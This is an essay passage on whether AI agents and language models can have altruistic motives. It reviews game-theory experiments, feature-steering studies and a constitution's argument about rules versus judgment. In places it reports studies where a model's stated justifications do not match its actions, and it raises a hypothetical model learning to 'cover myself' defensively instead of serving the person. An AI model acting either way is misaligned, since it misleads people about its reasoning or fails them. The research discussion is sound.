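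These methods can produce identical behaviour. Suppose two players get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, but if only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. Cooperating always adds 2 points to the players' combined total, so an agent rewarded with that total will learn to cooperate, and so will an agent rewarded with a point for each act of cooperation. We cannot tell from either agent's behaviour in this game which reward it had.

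Training an agent on the combined score does not establish that it cares about the other player, because the reward is only a number that the trainers use to adjust the program, and many different internal arrangements could produce a high score.

In an early example, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, let a concern for others evolve instead of writing it in by hand. Five simple agents (not language models) collected apples on a grid. In one game, apples grew only if somebody left the orchard to clean the water supply, which earned nothing. Each agent's reward was

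r = rᴱ + u(f)

where rᴱ is what the agent earned for itself, f describes how well each player has been doing or can expect to do, and u turns that information into extra reward. In the main version, all five players had the same u but different strategies. Simulated evolution favoured strategies that earned a lot for the individual, and versions of u that earned a lot for the whole group. Wang and colleagues report that this method resolved difficult dilemmas of this kind.

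Evolution selected each u for its effect on the group, so the origin of these agents' behaviour loosely resembles what Piccinini and Schulz call an altruistic mechanism. The agents also received their latest extra reward as an input, so how the others fared could affect what they did next. But an agent could learn from this input that cleaning brings reward without aiming at the others' good.

### From one game to four others

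In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained a language model on one game and tested whether its behaviour carried over to others. The model, Gemma2-2b-it, a small Google model from 2024, played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs above. The researchers never mentioned cooperation in the instructions. They called the moves "action1" and "action2", told the model what both players had done last time, and asked which action would get the highest score.

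The main opponent was tit-for-tat, a simple strategy that copies the other player's last move. Different copies of the model trained with different rewards:

| Reward | What the model earned | What it learned |
|---|---|---|
| **Selfish** | Its own points | To defect |
| **Norm** | −3 for defecting against a player who had just cooperated, otherwise 0 | Almost never to defect against a cooperator, and to cooperate more generally |
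| **Total welfare** | Both players' points added together | To cooperate |
| **Selfish plus norm** | Its own points, with the same penalty | To defect about half the time, but to avoid defecting against a cooperator |

The model trained on the selfish reward learned to defect against tit-for-tat, even though a player who keeps defecting soon earns only 1 point a round, compared with 3 for a player who keeps cooperating. So we shouldn't assume that an agent pursues whatever its reward measured.

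Tennant and colleagues then tested the trained models on four new games against an opponent that moved at random. They renamed the moves "action3" and "action4" so that the models couldn't repeat the old labels. In every game, the model trained with the norm reward almost always kept its norm, and it defected mostly after its opponent had defected. This suggests that it had learned to respond to the other player's behaviour and not just to prefer one label.

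The model with the total-welfare reward cooperated almost regardless of the game. In one of the new games, mutual "defection" gave each player 4 points, mutual cooperation gave each 1, and different moves gave both nothing. Against a random opponent, the players' combined score averages 4 points a round if the model always defects and 1 if it always cooperates. An agent that wanted both players to do well would have defected, as would one that wanted only its own points. The model had learned to cooperate in a game where cooperation raised the total, and it kept cooperating in this game even though that was worse for both players.

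Other tests suggest that even the successful transfer depended partly on how the game was presented. When Tennant and colleagues kept the original labels but swapped their meanings, the selfish model appeared very moral and the moral models appeared worse, because each tended to choose the same label as before. Most changes to the layout of the payoff table made little difference. But when the researchers reversed both its rows and its columns, the selfish models cooperated more than the moral ones. The selfish models now chose "cooperate" about as often as they had chosen "defect", apparently because "cooperate" had moved to the corner of the table where "defect" had been.

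The models behaved much as before when the instructions gave the payoffs in sentences instead of a table. When they had to choose between cleaning the house with a flatmate and waiting for him to do it alone, with no points at stake, their choices became closer to random, though they still leaned the way they had been trained. A person who had come to care about fairness in the game would probably recognise the question of fairness more easily in the flatmate's case.

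### One word in the instructions

In the dictator game, a language model often gives more than people do. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a 2024 Meta model much smaller than today's leading systems. With neutral instructions, it gave away an average of 46.4% of its money, compared with about 28% for people in earlier experiments. It gave 49.1% when told that it was "a generous decision maker" and 22.1% when the word "generous" was replaced with "selfish".

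The recipient wanted the money just as much in each version, so a stable concern for him should have produced similar gifts. But the word "selfish" may have worked as an instruction to play a part, so the lower gifts don't show that the model had no motive to share under the neutral wording. The model may also have been playing a part under the neutral wording, since its makers trained it to be a helpful assistant.

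Its behaviour in a trust game is harder to reconcile with concern for the recipient. In this game, an investor can send money to another player, the amount grows on the way, and the other player may return some of it. Each dollar sent therefore gives the recipient more than in a dictator game, and may cost the investor less. Yet the model invested only 16.4% of its money. It may have learned that people split money when asked to divide it and are careful when asked to invest it.

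Models' behaviour also depends on what they stand to lose. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) tested models in repeated prisoner's dilemmas and public-goods games where moral norms conflicted with the players' incentives. It reports that models often failed to act on the moral context even when it was explicit, particularly if doing so would lower their payoff. People who have only weakly internalised a norm behave similarly, so this doesn't show that the models had no motive at all. It does suggest that generosity in a game with nothing at stake is poor evidence of a strong motive.

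### Changing what happens inside

If an agent shares because of some internal state, altering that state should change how much it shares. Zhang and colleagues tested this with a sparse autoencoder, a program that breaks a model's internal activity into many "features", which often correspond to recognisable ideas. They found the 2,048 features that best distinguished the generous instructions from the selfish ones. Some made words like "split" and "equal" more likely, and others did the same for words like "zero" and "minimal".

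The researchers then kept the generous instructions but gave some of the features the values they had under the selfish instructions. Gifts fell by 10.3 percentage points when they changed features that were more active in tasks requiring several steps of reasoning, and by 0.6 points when they changed an equal number of features chosen at random from the rest of the set.

They also combined the features into a single adjustment that could push the model towards generosity or selfishness under neutral instructions. They derived it from the dictator game, but it also worked in other games. In the trust game, it raised investment from 16.4% to 43.2% in one direction and cut it to 2.8% in the other. It hardly changed the model's answers to three short arithmetic puzzles, so it wasn't just making the model choose larger numbers.

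This is better evidence of a general cause of sharing than behaviour in any one game could be, but it is less clear what the cause represents. The researchers included dictator games in which the recipient got four times what the model gave, or only a quarter of it. With $100, a dictator who wants both people to end up with the same amount should give $20 in the first game and $80 in the second. One who wants the largest total should give everything in the first and nothing in the second. The generous adjustment increased giving in both games. That rules out a simple concern for the total, because each extra dollar given in the second game reduces the total by 75 cents. The adjustment could still be a push towards helping the recipient, or just towards giving.

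Zhang and colleagues also found far more features associated with negative feelings than with positive ones. They suggest that the model's choices may have more to do with avoiding states such as guilt than with seeking moral satisfaction. Their own experiment gives a reason to doubt this, since changing the features linked to feelings had little effect on giving. They also warn that their labels for the features are descriptive and don't show that the model has human-like mental processes.

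A model's explanation of its choices may not reveal its motive. In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) made similar adjustments for altruism, forgiveness and expectations about other players. The adjustments changed both what models did and how they justified it, but the justifications did not always match the behaviour, so a model can sound more or less altruistic than it acts. Sun and Zhang also found that the adjustment for a model's own conduct was partly distinct from the adjustment for what it expected of others. This matters because a player may cooperate only because it expects its partner to.

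Zhang and colleagues read the size of each gift from the model's next word, and Tennant and colleagues told their model not to explain its reasoning, so their results may not hold for models that reason at length before answering. Such reasoning could lead a model to consider what the recipient needs, or how much it would gain by keeping the money.

### Doing what is appropriate

Joel Leibo and colleagues (2024) explain sharing by people and machines in the same way. According to *Alignment*, lecture slides by Moore and Gottlieb, they think an actor implicitly asks what kind of situation this is, what kind of person she is, and what such a person does in such a situation. On their account, what is appropriate depends on the context, and acting appropriately is usually automatic. They want to know how societies function even though their members don't all hold the same values.

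This account fits much of the evidence. In List's experiment, the option of taking money may have changed what kind of situation people thought they were in. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the word "selfish" changed what kind of person the model was supposed to be. Both changes affected how much the recipient got.

The account is hard to disprove, though, because if a model shares in one game and not in another, we can always say that it treated them as different kinds of situation. To test the account, we would need to find out beforehand what people consider appropriate in each game, as Krupka and Weber did. Some human behaviour also seems to contradict it. Batson's participants, for example, favoured someone out of empathy even when they thought it unfair.

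A person can have a further motive as well as a sense of what is appropriate. The carer may know that people in her position usually share, and still share because the stranger is hungry. The account would explain the trained agent's sharing without any such motive, but it doesn't show that nobody has one.

### Right answers and right reasons

In a 2026 paper in *Nature*, Haas and colleagues distinguish moral performance from moral competence. UAB Reporter (2026), a university news service, explains that performance means producing morally appropriate answers, while competence means producing them based on morally relevant considerations. The distinction resembles the view that moral worth depends on acting for the right reasons. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) calls the danger of testing only performance a "facsimile problem", because a model may imitate moral reasoning without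 any underlying stable commitments.

Haas and colleagues propose tests that models can't pass by remembering what people have written. The questions should be new, and researchers should vary the wording and format, because models have sometimes given opposite answers to the same question when it changed from multiple choice to a short written answer. Researchers should also vary the facts, since a competent model's answer should change only when the new facts are morally relevant. For example, lying to your spouse is normally wrong but may be fine if you are planning a surprise party, whereas the day of the week makes no difference.

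We can apply the same test to sharing by telling a model that the recipient hasn't eaten since yesterday, and then that the money is in a blue envelope. If the colour affects how much the model gives as much as the hunger does, the model isn't responding to the reasons for giving. Gemma's sensitivity to the corners of a table is a failure of this kind.

The philosopher Joshua May, who co-wrote the paper, told UAB Reporter that he doesn't believe current systems have moral competence, though future ones might. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) is more optimistic about what models know. It found that leading models, when asked to list what a good moral analysis of a case should cover, included 83–89% of the considerations human writers had listed. It argues that some earlier tests underrated models by not drawing out everything they could say, but it leaves open whether this performance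 amounts to genuine competence.

Even a model that passed all these tests might not want to share. It could identify every reason for giving to a hungry man, weigh them correctly, and keep the money, just as three-year-olds say they should share equally and then keep most of the stickers. Passing would show that a model can recognise good reasons for sharing, but to establish a motive we would also have to show that recognising them leads it to share.

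### Can a narrow rule teach the wrong lesson?

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026) describes the values that the AI company Anthropic hopes to give its Claude models. It compares clear rules with good judgment as ways to guide a model. Rules make behaviour more predictable, violations easier to spot, and the model harder to manipulate. But they can't cover every situation and may do harm when a model follows them rigidly. Anthropic keeps a few absolute rules for very serious cases and otherwise prefers to cultivate judgment and "genuine care and ethical motivation".

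One of its reasons is that a model can learn more from a rule than the rule itself. Suppose Anthropic trained Claude always to recommend professional help when someone raised an emotional topic, even in unusual cases where this wasn't in the person's interest. Askell and colleagues think Claude might generalise from this that it is the kind of entity that cares more about "covering myself" than about the person's needs. It could then behave defensively in situations unrelated to emotions.

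A rule of equal division could go wrong in the same way. If trainers rewarded an agent for giving half its food even to people who had just eaten, it might learn that looking fair matters more than whether anyone benefits. In *Claude's new constitution*, Askell and colleagues say that Anthropic therefore explains its reasons to its models instead of only telling them what to do. They describe the danger as their current understanding, and acknowledge that Claude's behaviour may not always match the constitution.

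*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) tested a related idea, that a model trained on a set of principles will follow even those its later training examples don't cover. Some models first trained on a charter with seven clauses, and then all of them trained on examples that required only five of the clauses. With or without the charter, the models learned to follow those five. On the other two, training on the charter raised compliance from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-air and from 26% to 37% in a 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma.

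The charter had some effect beyond the examples, but even the better model broke the clauses it hadn't practised about half the time. This counts against relying on a written statement of principles to fill the gaps in a model's training. The experiment doesn't show whether models learn bad lessons from narrow rules, because it didn't compare rules with judgment or test for harmful changes of character.

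*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) describes a design that comes closer. Models are given the same five rules in one of three forms: with no reason, with the reason that the model's constitution assigns them, or with four of the rules derived from the fifth. Later training rewards the models for misbehaving, which can show whether reasons help them keep following the rules. The design is less informative about care for others, because the fifth rule is to be pro-America.

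### What would count as a motive?

On a functional view, a motive is anything that functions as one, regardless of what it is made of. Brophy's *Black Box Deployed* (2025) takes this approach to moral agency in general. He argues that older criteria relied on our being able to see how a machine reached its decisions, which we can't do with language models. He proposes ten functional criteria to replace them, including sensitivity to context.

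On the functional view, an agent has a motive to share only if it has a state that represents some outcome and steers it towards that outcome by different routes as circumstances change. The motive is altruistic only if the outcome is that another person gets what he wants. Zhang and colleagues found internal features that influence giving in several games, which is part of what we would look for. But features that favour the words "split" and "equal" may represent equal division rather than the recipient's good.

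An experiment could separate these possibilities. Suppose a model learns that the recipient will lose a much larger welfare payment if he receives any money. If it wants him to be better off, it should keep everything, and if it wants equal shares, it should still give him half. Researchers could check whether the features that make it give in the ordinary game also make it keep the money in this one. If the same features did both, and the model behaved the same way when the wording changed, a functionalist would have good reason to say that it had an altruistic motive.

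Other philosophers would still say that something was missing, because caring about someone partly means feeling something about how they fare. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) observes that accounts of human moral judgment usually include emotion and bodily experience as well as inference. It concludes that if moral competence requires motivation and concern for others, current language models don't have it. On this view, a feature that makes the word "sad" more likely is not evidence of sadness, and the experiment with the welfare payment could not settle whether an agent cares about others.

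The two views may be closer than they look. Moore and Gottlieb quote the philosopher Peter Railton, who thinks of affect as more than aroused emotion. He describes it as the brain's capacity to combine many kinds of information and redirect attention, memory, motivation and readiness to act, all at once, to meet a challenge. We could look for this capacity in a machine. None of these experiments addresses whether it would also feel like anything to the machine.

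The claim that a motive requires feeling is also more plausible for some motives than for others. Kant's grieving philanthropist helps people from duty alone, and few philosophers would say he has no motive. He is conscious, though, and someone might insist that even a motive of principle requires consciousness. But a lack of sympathy would much more clearly rule out a machine's caring about others than its sharing on principle.
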